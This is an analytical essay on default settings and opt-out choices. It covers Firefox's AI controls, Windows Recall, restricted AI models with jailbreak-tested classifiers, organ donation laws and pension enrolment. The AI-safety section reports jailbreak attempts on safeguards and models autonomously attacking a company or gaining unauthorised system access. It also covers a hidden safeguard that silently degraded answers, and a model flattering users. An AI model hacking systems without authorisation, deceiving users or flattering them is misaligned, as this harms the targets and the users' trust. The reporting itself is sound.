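Microsoft replied that the tool did not bypass any security boundary, because such access was "consistent with intended protections and existing controls". This reply has some merit, since malware running under a person's account can usually read that person's files. But Recall creates a long visual history that the malware would not otherwise find. In 2024, Microsoft also wrote that Recall's time limits would restrict malware trying to "ride along" with the owner's sign-in, which is close to what Hagenah's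 tool does.

The opt-in did not remove this weakness, but it limited the exposure to people who chose to use Recall. The original default would have exposed every Copilot+ owner who had not found the setting and turned Recall off. Microsoft does not appear to have published how many people opted in. GeekWire reports that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs can run Recall, so the share using it must be lower.

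Windows Central's *You won* reported in January 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form and might rework or rename it. The sources did not say whether "failed" meant few people had turned it on. An opt-in feature with a bad reputation would probably have had few users even if it worked well.

By October, Microsoft was testing Project Pantheon, an app in which people save chosen items and search them later. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, contrasts this with Recall's automatic recording. Pantheon's users choose each item they save, whereas Recall's users decide once and then have to remember what to exclude. Some people reject even the milder idea. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* quotes someone who had never in their life "wanted a tool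 like Recall".

### Firefox's "kill switch"

On 16 December 2025 Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla's new chief executive, announced on the company's blog that Firefox would "evolve into a modern AI browser". In the same post, Mozilla promised that AI would always be a choice and that people could easily turn it off. Many users seem to have reacted only to the plan for an AI browser. Futurism's *AI Kill Switch Engaged* quotes one user who had returned to Firefox a year earlier because it was "the last AI-free browser".

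Mozilla responded within three days by promising an option, which its staff had been calling the AI kill switch, to disable every AI feature (dates from Techzine's *Mozilla tries to quell turmoil, promises AI ‘kill switch’*). Enzor-DeMeo later said that Mozilla had already planned the switch and that the protest made him bring it forward.

Firefox 148 added a setting labelled "Block AI enhancements" on 24 February 2026. According to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, people can also manage five features separately: page translation, image descriptions in PDFs, suggested tab groups, summaries of links and a chatbot in the sidebar. Blocking everything also hides the pop-ups that promote AI features and blocks any AI features that Mozilla adds later.

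The default was already milder than many protesters assumed. Each feature can be Available, Enabled or Blocked. In the forum thread *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, a Firefox product manager explained that an Available feature is visible but does not run or download anything until the user agrees to it. So Firefox made running the features opt-in and seeing them opt-out. Even a user who liked the new controls asked what "Available" meant.

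Others in the thread wanted Mozilla to block AI by default or ask people about it during setup. One called the confirmation screen that appears before blocking a dark pattern, a design that steers people away from a choice. The complaint is reasonable, because blocking AI is easy to undo and hardly needs a warning. Several commenters said they were leaving for LibreWolf, a browser without AI features.

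### Why so few people used it

Enzor-DeMeo (2026) wrote in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that "almost nobody used" Firefox's option to turn off AI features. In the months after it launched, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features. People were more likely to turn off features that felt like generative AI, and most kept tools such as translation.

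Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, so the 1% who used its AI kill switch are about two million people. The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* suggests that most people who had asked for the switch either never used it or found some of the features worth keeping. The figures can't support that, because nobody tracked the people who protested, and all of them could be among the two million who turned off AI. The forum thread about the switch had 138 replies. The same article reports 1.5 million sign-ups for Firefox's free VPN, a privacy tool that was then about a month old. That is fewer people than used the kill switch, but nobody described the VPN as unwanted.

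Still, about 96% of users changed nothing, which has at least three possible explanations. The simplest is that most of them do not mind the AI features. Since the features did not run until someone agreed to them, a person who disliked AI could ignore the chatbot and had little reason to use the switch. This explains well why so few people used it, but it applies both to people who would rather not see AI in their browser and to people who are happy to have it. Enzor-DeMeo himself warns against concluding that people love AI, and cites a Pew survey in which 59% of American adults were not confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

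Another possibility is that most people never saw the switch. It sits in its own section of the settings, and people often keep a default because they don't notice they have a choice. Mozilla could reply that the protest got wide press coverage, but readers of technology news are not typical Firefox users.

The people who objected most may also have left Firefox before the switch existed. Ten weeks passed between the announcement and Firefox 148, and objectors could move to one of several browsers that reuse Firefox's public code. One of these is Waterfox, whose developer refuses to add language models on privacy grounds (Kontos (2026), in *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*). The former Mozilla employee who writes hidde.blog thought most of Firefox's AI features were sensible and welcomed the switch, but was already using a version of the browser without AI.

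The usage figures only weakly support this last explanation. PiunikaWeb (2026) cites Statcounter estimates that Firefox's market share fell from 5.88% in June 2025 to 3.79% in May 2026. But the decline was gradual and had begun before the announcement. Statcounter also measures browser use with a website script that ad blockers can stop, although people block ads in other browsers too.

Mozilla's *This Week in Data* (2026) shows monthly users roughly flat at about 200 million from 2021 to January 2026, and two Mozilla engineers gave the same figure that July (Mansfeld and Inden, *A Browser's Perspective*, 2026). A mass departure is therefore unlikely, but a loss of two million people, as many as used the kill switch, would be too small to show in these rounded figures.

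The 1% may also be too low. Firefox sends Mozilla data about how people use it unless they turn this off, as Mozilla's *Data Collection* explains. People who turn it off seem more likely than most to object to AI. Mozilla does not appear to have published how it calculated the 1%, but if it used this data, it missed those people.

### What would settle it

About 4% of users changed something in Firefox's AI settings. Knowing how many opened the settings page would help Mozilla interpret that figure. If only 5% opened it, nearly everyone who found the controls used them, and the total was low mostly because few people looked. If 40% opened it, most people who saw the controls were content to leave them alone.

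An experiment would measure opinion better than the kill switch figure does. Mozilla could randomly assign new users to the current design, a version that blocks AI by default, or a version that asks them to choose at setup. The kill switch figure would be a fair guide to opinion if 2% refused AI when asked, but badly misleading if 40% did. Some people would answer without caring much, so Mozilla would also need to check how many later changed their minds.

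Neither method would count the people who had already left. To count them, Mozilla would need to compare departures between 16 December and 24 February with the same weeks in earlier years, because Firefox use drops every year around the holidays. People who had moved to LibreWolf or Waterfox could then be surveyed about why they left.

Without such data, the volume of the protest is weak evidence of how many Firefox users objected. It depends on how strongly people feel and how easily they can reach an audience, so a few thousand angry people can get wide news coverage whether they represent 1% of users or half. The settings figures, by contrast, leave out people who object but never change their settings. Mozilla's decision was sensible however many users objected, because the switch took nothing from people who wanted the features. The number of critics hardly mattered with Recall, because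 a few researchers had shown that malware could read the database.

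## Risky capabilities: restricted models, hidden safeguards and military use

A Firefox user can block AI in their browser, but that doesn't stop a stranger from using a powerful AI model to attack their hospital. For hacking and dangerous biology, the launch default that matters is what a model will do for someone the company knows nothing about. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gated access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. Public anger changed several of the two companies' decisions about risk within days, and the angry users often wanted fewer restrictions.

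### One model with two sets of limits

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, partly because it was unusually good at getting past computer security. Google Cloud offered it to a select group of customers from 7 April (Gerstenhaber, 2026). Access came through Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted to give these defenders a head start, and said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

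On 9 June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. The classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for distillation, which means attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious enough to catch some harmless requests.

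Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release. The company justified its change of mind with testing. A bounty programme ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards for a wide range of requests. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt, and Anthropic wrote that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible.

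Anthropic was strictest on biology and chemistry, sending most requests in those fields to the weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, describes an experiment that helps explain why. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three that had one. Six teams are too few to prove much, but if the model can make up for missing expertise in protecting crops, it might do the same for someone designing a weapon.

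Anthropic kept this arrangement in later versions. Users get Fable with its limits by default, and organisations that want those limits lifted must apply. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) describes verification programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can seek access to Mythos. On Fable, most flagged cybersecurity questions still go to Opus 4.8, while biology questions go to the newer Opus 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*.

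The safeguards also changed a data default. From June, Anthropic kept everything customers sent to these models for 30 days, including business customers' data, so that it could investigate attacks. It promised not to train on the data, but admitted that the new rule had "real costs" in its relations with customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company introduced new privacy safeguards for business users in September. By November Anthropic was developing a system to monitor for misuse inside a customer's own storage, and in the meantime eligible customers could use Fable without the 30-day rule.

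### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 had a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described in its 319-page system card but left out of the launch post's list. It covered requests for help building the most advanced AI models, including help designing AI chips or the systems that train a model. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original wording, under which this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. The original system card ruled out a silent switch to a less capable model, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes one in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

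Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and the safeguard would enforce that rule.

AI researchers objected almost immediately. The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called the practice "secret sabotage", according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

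Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models, made the fullest case against the hidden safeguards in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible filters on hacking and biology frustrating, but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them. He asked why AI research did not get visible filters too, and suspected that the hidden safeguards had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead than with safety.

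Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves itself, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. This is a good objection, since the risk Anthropic described also applies to its own work. Anthropic could reply that it has better safeguards than its rivals, but not many of them will be persuaded while the rule also protects its market position.

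The visible filters affected up to one session in 20, far more than the hidden safeguard, yet researchers were angrier about the hidden one. That was reasonable because, unlike a visible filter, a hidden safeguard gives everyone doing similar work a reason to doubt their results, even if it never affected them. A researcher who gets a poor answer might abandon a good idea without learning that a safeguard had weakened the answer. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in general, but nobody could tell when it applied to them.

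### What the protest changed

Anthropic gave way within two days of the launch. It apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests about AI development would visibly go to Opus 4.8, like those about hacking and biology. Developers who connect their own software to Claude would get a reason for each refusal. Their flagged requests fail by default, and they must opt in to have Anthropic pass them to another model automatically.

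Anthropic said it hid the safeguard to release Fable quickly, according to the explanation Willison reproduces. People can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. If this reasoning is right, the visible version probably blocked more legitimate work, at least at first. Anthropic does not appear to have published a new estimate.

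The change gave users notice, but Anthropic still limits Fable's help with frontier AI development and now also cites national security as a reason. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the loss of trust, and later events support his view. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the company made this denial in late November, saying it had removed the undisclosed safeguards in June and blaming some of the recent reports on a model that was too cautious. Anthropic may well be right, but a user who gets a bad answer has no easy way to check.

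### A government order and looser biology filters

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the American government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

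In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It reported that every other model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

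The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a stricter classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The change followed a report from another company and a government order, with no public campaign behind it.

Users pressed for looser safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in its June statement that many of them found the safeguards too broad. In August it cut biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Blocking harmless medical questions keeps useful answers from people, so this may have been the right correction. Outsiders can't tell how much risk it added without knowing which requests Anthropic now allows.

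### How OpenAI limits its cyber models

OpenAI began by checking who its users were, and let in far more of them than Anthropic did. It started a pilot in February 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026). By April it planned to give a more permissive model to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed verification checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic was then limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations.

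OpenAI set three levels of access for GPT-5.5. Everyone got standard safeguards, which allowed ordinary security work such as reviewing and patching code. Verified defenders got more precise safeguards for tasks such as analysing malicious software. OpenAI required stronger verification for a separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could help with authorised attacks that test a system's defences. An ordinary security worker had a better chance of getting the right level of help under this system than under Anthropic's two-way split in June.

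OpenAI became more cautious after July, when models it was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company, without human direction. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI previewed its next model, Astra, around the start of September, it said only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber capabilities. This brought OpenAI's policy on its strongest capabilities close to Anthropic's.

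Under Daybreak, OpenAI's later access programme, the company considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security for others. Even after approval, an administrator must enable access for each user or project. According to OpenAI, even approved customers get the standard safeguards on its GPT-6.1 Terra model if they leave out the access setting.

Vetting can still fail if an approved employee misuses the model or someone steals their account. Neither company appears to have published how often this happens or how many applicants it turns away, so it is hard to say which approach is safer. OpenAI's wider access probably helped more defenders but also created more accounts worth stealing.

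### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

In the dispute over military use, the protesters wanted tighter rules. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to give the American Department of War full access to Claude because the proposed terms would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which limits how military agencies and defence contractors can use its products. In June, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had refused to change the label and that a federal court case was still unresolved.

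OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department in late February. The first version let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. Altman said the agreement respected limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it relied heavily on existing law and the department's policies to enforce them. That reassured few critics, who saw OpenAI taking a contract its rival had refused on principle.

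On Saturday 28 February, ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295%, according to Samaa TV. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American App Store. About 100 OpenAI employees and 796 Google employees signed an open letter accusing the government of playing the companies off against each other, and urging their leaders to "stand together". The uninstall figure is hard to interpret without the usual daily number, and some people who deleted the app may have kept their accounts. But ChatGPT users could easily switch to a rival app, while few of the protesters in earlier disputes could leave so easily.

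Altman admitted that OpenAI's handling of the deal had been "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced amendments. The new terms explicitly prohibited intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of American citizens or nationals. Intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would need a specific change to the contract to use the technology.

The protest changed the terms of OpenAI's agreement but did not end the military work. The ban covers only "intentional" surveillance of Americans, which leaves room for collecting their data while targeting someone else. It also doesn't protect foreigners, who include many ChatGPT users. The reported amendments concerned surveillance, not weapons. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the lost users or the unhappy staff did more to bring about the changes.

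### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, six months before the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users objected because they had built their work around GPT-4o, while others missed its warmth and described the change as losing a friend. In response, Altman promised within about a day to restore it for paying subscribers.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In late August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that his conversations with the chatbot had encouraged him. The users who wanted GPT-4o back weren't asking for those harms, but the warmth they missed was closely related to the flattery OpenAI had tried to remove.

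OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. The model's supporters protested again, but this time OpenAI did not back down.

Individual choice makes more sense for GPT-4o than for a hacking model, because the person who chooses GPT-4o bears most of the risk. An adult who knows about its flattery and still prefers it has a fair claim to keep using it. But the flattery may also affect users' judgement about whether to stop, and their families share any resulting harm without having a say in the choice.

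### Why the public cannot opt in to other people's risks

An opt-in rule works when a company can leave out the people who have not agreed. OpenAI could try to keep one person's face out of Sora, and Anthropic can leave one user's chats out of its training data. But if a model helps someone start an epidemic or attack the power grid, the company can't limit the harm to people who agreed. The user's consent doesn't protect the others at risk, some of whom have never heard of the model, just as it didn't protect the people in Grok's edited photos.

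If Anthropic had asked everyone for permission before releasing Fable, some people would have refused, and it could not have released the model only to the rest of the world. It would have had to either let a single refusal block the release for everyone or ignore the refusals. A majority vote would avoid that choice, but it would be a collective decision rather than individual consent, and the people who were outvoted would still bear the risk.

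Holding a model back also affects people who never agreed to the restriction. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who relies on the software is safer, including people who oppose the technology. A hospital whose security team has no access to the model may have to wait for that help while attackers improve. So a restricted release, unlike an unticked newsletter box, affects even people who do nothing.

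Access rules for customers can't prevent dangers that arise before a model's launch or outside its official release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic also warned in its June system card that a determined, well-resourced state might have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biology capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

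Someone therefore has to decide on the public's behalf, and at present the companies mostly do. Officials can also step in, as they did with the government's June order, but that order was crude. It cut off users everywhere for more than two weeks, and the letter to Anthropic contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It has since promised to let American officials test its most capable models and their safeguards before release. That gives the public some representation, at least in the United States, although the promise is voluntary and officials may not publish what they find.

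## Organ donation: consent rates and actual donations

Apart from Mozilla, few of the companies in these disputes have published how many people changed a default. Governments have kept such records on organ donation for decades, and several have switched from opt-in to opt-out (usually called presumed or deemed consent). Researchers can therefore check how many people the new default enrolled and whether it led to more transplants.

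In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein proposed that countries could save lives by switching to opt-out organ donation. In *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum credit the 2003 article with prompting much of the later research.

### The 2003 findings

Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group would be non-donors unless they changed their status, another would be donors unless they changed it, and a third had to choose. Under opt-in 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. Changing the answer took one click, so effort explains little of the gap. Most people seemed to favour donation when they had to choose.

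The two researchers also compared consent rates in eleven European countries. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) gives the averages as about 15% in the four opt-in countries and 98% in the seven opt-out countries. The rate was 12% in Germany and 99.98% in neighbouring Austria. The Netherlands, then opt-in, reached only 27.5% even after sending out more than 12 million letters asking people to register.

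The 98% includes everyone who had not objected, even people who had never heard of the rule, so the comparison mainly shows that few people in either group of countries changed their default status. Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donations. Consent was about six times higher in opt-out countries, but they had only 16% more donors per million people.

### Between the register and the operation

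Most people on a donor register never become donors, because very few deaths allow it. *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation* (Kessler and Roth, 2025) reports that about 1.5% of deaths in the United States, or 35,000 to 40,000 a year, happen in a way that makes organ transplantation possible. Over the same period the country averaged 7,228 deceased donors a year.

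Steffel and colleagues write that families almost always make the final decision about donation, officially or unofficially. This was already true under opt-in. According to *Physician Experiences with Communicating Organ Donation with the Relatives*, Dutch families agreed to donation in 87% to 94% of cases when the patient had registered as a donor. When the patient had not registered a choice, the decision fell to the family, and in 2017 families refused 70% of the time.

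In most countries, doctors ask the family about donation both before and after a switch to opt-out, so the switch doesn't by itself decide whether someone who recorded no choice becomes a donor. After the switch, doctors can say that the law presumes consent, but the family learns little from this about what the patient wanted. Dallacker and colleagues cite an estimate that a switch alone would raise organ recovery by 0% to 5% if doctors respect families' wishes.

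Hospitals also need staff who can recognise a potential donor, talk to the family and arrange the surgery in time. Spain adopted an opt-out rule in 1979, but its donation rate only began to rise ten years later. Dallacker and colleagues point to other changes, including a national network of transplant coordinators and training programmes. By 2022 Spain had 46.7 donors per million people, according to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*.

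### Five countries that switched

Opt-out countries differ from opt-in countries in many ways besides the default, so Dallacker and colleagues followed individual countries over time. They identified 39 opt-out countries, but only five had usable data from before and after a real change in the default: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales.

The study modelled the odds that a member of the population became a deceased donor in each country and year. The model gave every country its own starting level and yearly growth, with one term for years when the opt-out rule was in force and another for the pandemic years, 2020 to 2022. If the new default had worked, donations should have risen above the country's existing trend once the rule began.

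Switching the default did not produce a detectable rise in donations. The odds of donation grew by an average of 2.69% a year whatever the default. The estimated effect of switching was a 1.67% fall in the odds, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. The study's calculations favoured a model without the policy change by about 160 to 1. The method could detect a large shock, since it picked up a fall of about 20% in the odds during the pandemic. A further test found no sign that growth had sped up gradually after the switch.

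Studies that ignore this steady growth can overstate the effect of a switch. At 2.69% a year, the odds rise by about 30% in ten years, so a government that compared donations five years before a switch with donations five years afterward could see a large increase that would have happened anyway.

The study's title makes a broader claim than data from five countries can support. Most of the other 34 countries lacked sufficient data, often because they had switched before reliable records began, and England and the Netherlands had switched too recently to include. The model estimates a single effect for all five countries, which could hide a gain in one and a loss in another. The study has no comparison group, so a hospital funding crisis at the time of a switch could have offset a real gain. In Chile, Sweden and Wales, doctors needed the family's consent, so the results provide little evidence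 about stricter laws.

### Studies that found gains

Steffel and colleagues reviewed 14 studies comparing countries and found that donation rates averaged roughly 30% higher under opt-out. Their table lists three studies that found no reliable difference, although they describe the advantage as consistent. Five of the 14 did not adjust statistically for other differences between countries, and one of those compared a single Austrian hospital with a single American one. Some of the better-controlled studies still found gains. Abadie and Gay, for example, adjusted for health spending, death rates and religion across 22 countries and found donation rates 16% to 32% higher under opt-out.

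Even careful adjustment for differences between countries may not isolate the effect of an opt-out law. In *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, Felder and Abbasi (2025) studied 26 countries from 2002 to 2022. Ten of the 16 opt-out countries had Catholic majorities, compared with two of the ten opt-in countries, and all five countries with English-style common law used opt-in. After adjusting for religion and health spending, they still found about nine more transplants from deceased donors per million people under opt-out. But only the Netherlands changed its rule during those years, so almost all of that difference comes from comparing different countries. If Spain's coordinators raise its donation rate, some of the difference may be due to their work rather than the law.

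Studies of single countries before and after a switch mostly found increases too. In Belgium, kidney donations roughly doubled within three years of the 1986 law, much faster than the usual upward trend would explain. But transplant surgery was expanding quickly at the time, and the Belgian studies did not adjust for that. In Chile, however, donations fell by 29% over the two years after the switch, while family refusals rose.

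*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger design, comparing six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that stayed opt-in throughout. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, or 7%, in the countries that switched relative to those that had not. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 19%, so the result is consistent with either a modest gain or no gain.

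Argentina and Wales, which are also in the five-country study, each gained about five donors per million in this comparison. Dallacker and colleagues assume that without the switch, each country would have continued on its own trend, while Güntürkün and colleagues assume that it would have moved in step with similar countries that kept opt-in. Nobody can observe either alternative. Together, the studies make a small average gain from opt-out plausible and a gain close to the change in consent rates very unlikely.

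### Fewer living donors

Opt-out laws do not cover living donors, who usually give a kidney to a relative. Güntürkün and colleagues found that living donors fell by 4.59 per million people, or 29%, after countries switched to opt-out. If that is right, the loss offsets much of any gain in deceased donors. The two kinds of donor are not equivalent, though, because a deceased donor can supply two kidneys and other organs, while patients tend to live longer with a kidney from a living donor.

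The researchers think that people under an opt-out rule assume the shortage is over. In their surveys and experiments, participants under opt-out were more likely to believe that supply met demand and less willing to donate to friends or strangers. Their willingness to donate to close family did not change. This explanation is plausible, but it probably can't account for the whole 29% drop. Donations to strangers made up only about 10% of living kidney donations in Britain in 2019–20, so even if all of them stopped, friends and distant relatives would have to account for much of the rest.

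The size of the fall is also uncertain. The same team's earlier version, *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults* (2024), used data only up to 2019 and put the fall at 62%. In the published version, the estimate is negative in all six countries but statistically clear only in England, Scotland and the Netherlands, which all switched during the pandemic. The researchers report that the estimate stayed negative when they left out 2020 to 2023, but that leaves only three countries.

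Felder and Abbasi instead used changes in deaths from accidents and violence. These deaths increase the supply of organs but should have little direct effect on whether someone gives a kidney to a sister. Felder and Abbasi estimated that each extra kidney from a deceased donor reduces living donations by about 0.36. At that rate, a country that gained deceased-donor kidneys by switching to opt-out would keep nearly two-thirds of the gain. The fall in living donation is therefore a reason to lower estimates of opt-out's benefits, but it is weak evidence that switching does harm overall.

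### England and the Netherlands

England switched to opt-out consent in May 2020. Advocates had hoped the change could save 700 lives a year, according to *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales*. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports the results so far for England and the Netherlands.

By January 2026, 40% of people in England had registered a yes and 4% a no. The law presumes consent for most of the others, but in recent years their families have refused in more than half of cases. Among all families staff approached, the share who agreed to donation fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. England had 1,432 deceased donors in 2019 and 1,207 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 21 per million people, less than half Spain's rate under a similar law.

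The new default probably did not cause the fall. An official evaluation reached that conclusion, and public opinion of the National Health Service fell sharply over the same period. In 2020, 70% of people told YouGov that the service was good, but since October 2022 more than 60% have consistently called it bad. Still, the law did not produce the promised increase. McLaughlin and Mays, who worked on the evaluation, write in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* (2024) that legislators made the law very "soft" so that the state would not appear to be taking organs. Hospitals also added the new rule to their old opt-in forms and procedures. In 2025 a government and health service working group advised staff not to bring up the law with grieving families, because it might provoke resistance.

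Before applying the default, the Dutch government wrote to the roughly seven million residents who had not registered, according to *Changing to an Opt Out System for Organ Donation*. Those who ignored two letters received a third, confirming that the register would list them as having "no objection". By January 2026, 34% had registered a yes, 31% a no, and 11% had left the decision to relatives or another person. The remaining 24% were listed as having "no objection" by default.

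This was close to an active choice, and it recorded many refusals that the old register had missed. Among potential donors whose entry hospital staff checked, the share with a registered no rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. Families agreed more often than before, partly because staff no longer approached many families of people who had refused. But with those refusals included, consent among all potential donors rose only from about 34% before the change to 36% afterwards, which could be due to chance.

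Dutch donor numbers rose to a record 360 in 2024. Jansen and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the opt-out rule alone, because more people were donating after euthanasia and new techniques let surgeons use more organs. Families may oppose both presumed and registered consent, which limited the default's effect, as *How clinicians discuss patients’ donor registrations of consent and presumed consent* explains.

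### Changing the question instead of the default

American law requires an affirmative statement before anyone joins a donor register, so states cannot presume consent. Many instead tried asking people to answer yes or no, encouraged by Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, in which 79% agreed to donate when they had to choose without a default. Kessler and Roth tested this approach on real registrations. They connected their software to the Massachusetts donor register, so 1,043 residents could change their actual status during the study. Some saw a box to tick if they wanted to register, while others had to answer yes or no.

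Among the 377 participants who were not already donors, the registration rate was two to four percentage points lower with the yes-or-no question than with the tick box, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out modest effects in either direction, but Kessler and Roth found a similar result in much larger data from driving licence offices in California, New York and Hawaii, which had all changed how they asked. Johnson and Goldstein had found a gap of 37 points when the choice was hypothetical.

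Kessler and Roth's result weakens the 2003 experiment as a guide to what people do when the decision is real, but it does not affect the 98% figure from European registers, because they did not test an opt-out rule. Asking again was more effective than rewording the question. All the participants had already had a chance to register when they got their licence or identity card, yet 27% of those who had not done so signed up in the study, and fewer than 1% of existing donors left the register. Some participants may have signed up because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

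A yes-or-no question can also reduce donations by recording a clear no. Kessler and Roth asked 803 other people whether relatives should donate the organs of someone who was not registered. When the person had left a box empty, 38% said yes, compared with 27% when the person had chosen "no". A government that wants as many organs as possible may therefore prefer the empty box, although the explicit refusal is more useful for following people's wishes.

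### When relatives cannot overrule the default

In Austria, doctors can recover organs without consulting relatives if the person never objected. *Opt In?* (Chan, Gupta and Xu, 2026) compared donations before and after legal changes across countries and found that opt-out laws were associated with more donations only where the authorities enforced them strictly and limited the family's power to refuse. Weaker laws were associated with negligible changes or declines. This helps explain why England and Austria can have the same default but very different results, although countries that adopt strict laws may also put more effort into donation in other ways.

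Strict enforcement treats the silence of someone who never knew about the rule as consent, and their family cannot correct it. It can also frighten people. Brazil introduced an opt-out law in 1997 and repealed it a year later, after many people feared that doctors would put collecting organs ahead of saving patients, according to Steffel and colleagues.

A default can greatly change a donor register within months, but it changes the number of transplants only when relatives, doctors and hospitals act on the register. An AI company can train on its users' chats without anyone else acting, so its default can affect the outcome much more directly.

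## Retirement saving: enrolment and long-run savings

When an employer enrols new workers in a pension by default, a share of every pay cheque goes into the plan until they opt out. For about 25 years, economists have studied American workers enrolled this way. The default quickly increases the number of workers in pension plans, but it adds much less to long-run savings than one would expect from the enrolment figures.

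### The first years of automatic enrolment

Many American employers offer a retirement account called a 401(k) plan. Workers pay in a percentage of their salary and get tax relief, and the employer often matches part of what they contribute. These plans were traditionally opt-in. Under automatic enrolment, which is an opt-out rule, the employer signs up new workers at a default rate, usually 3% to 6% of pay, and workers can change the rate or leave the plan.

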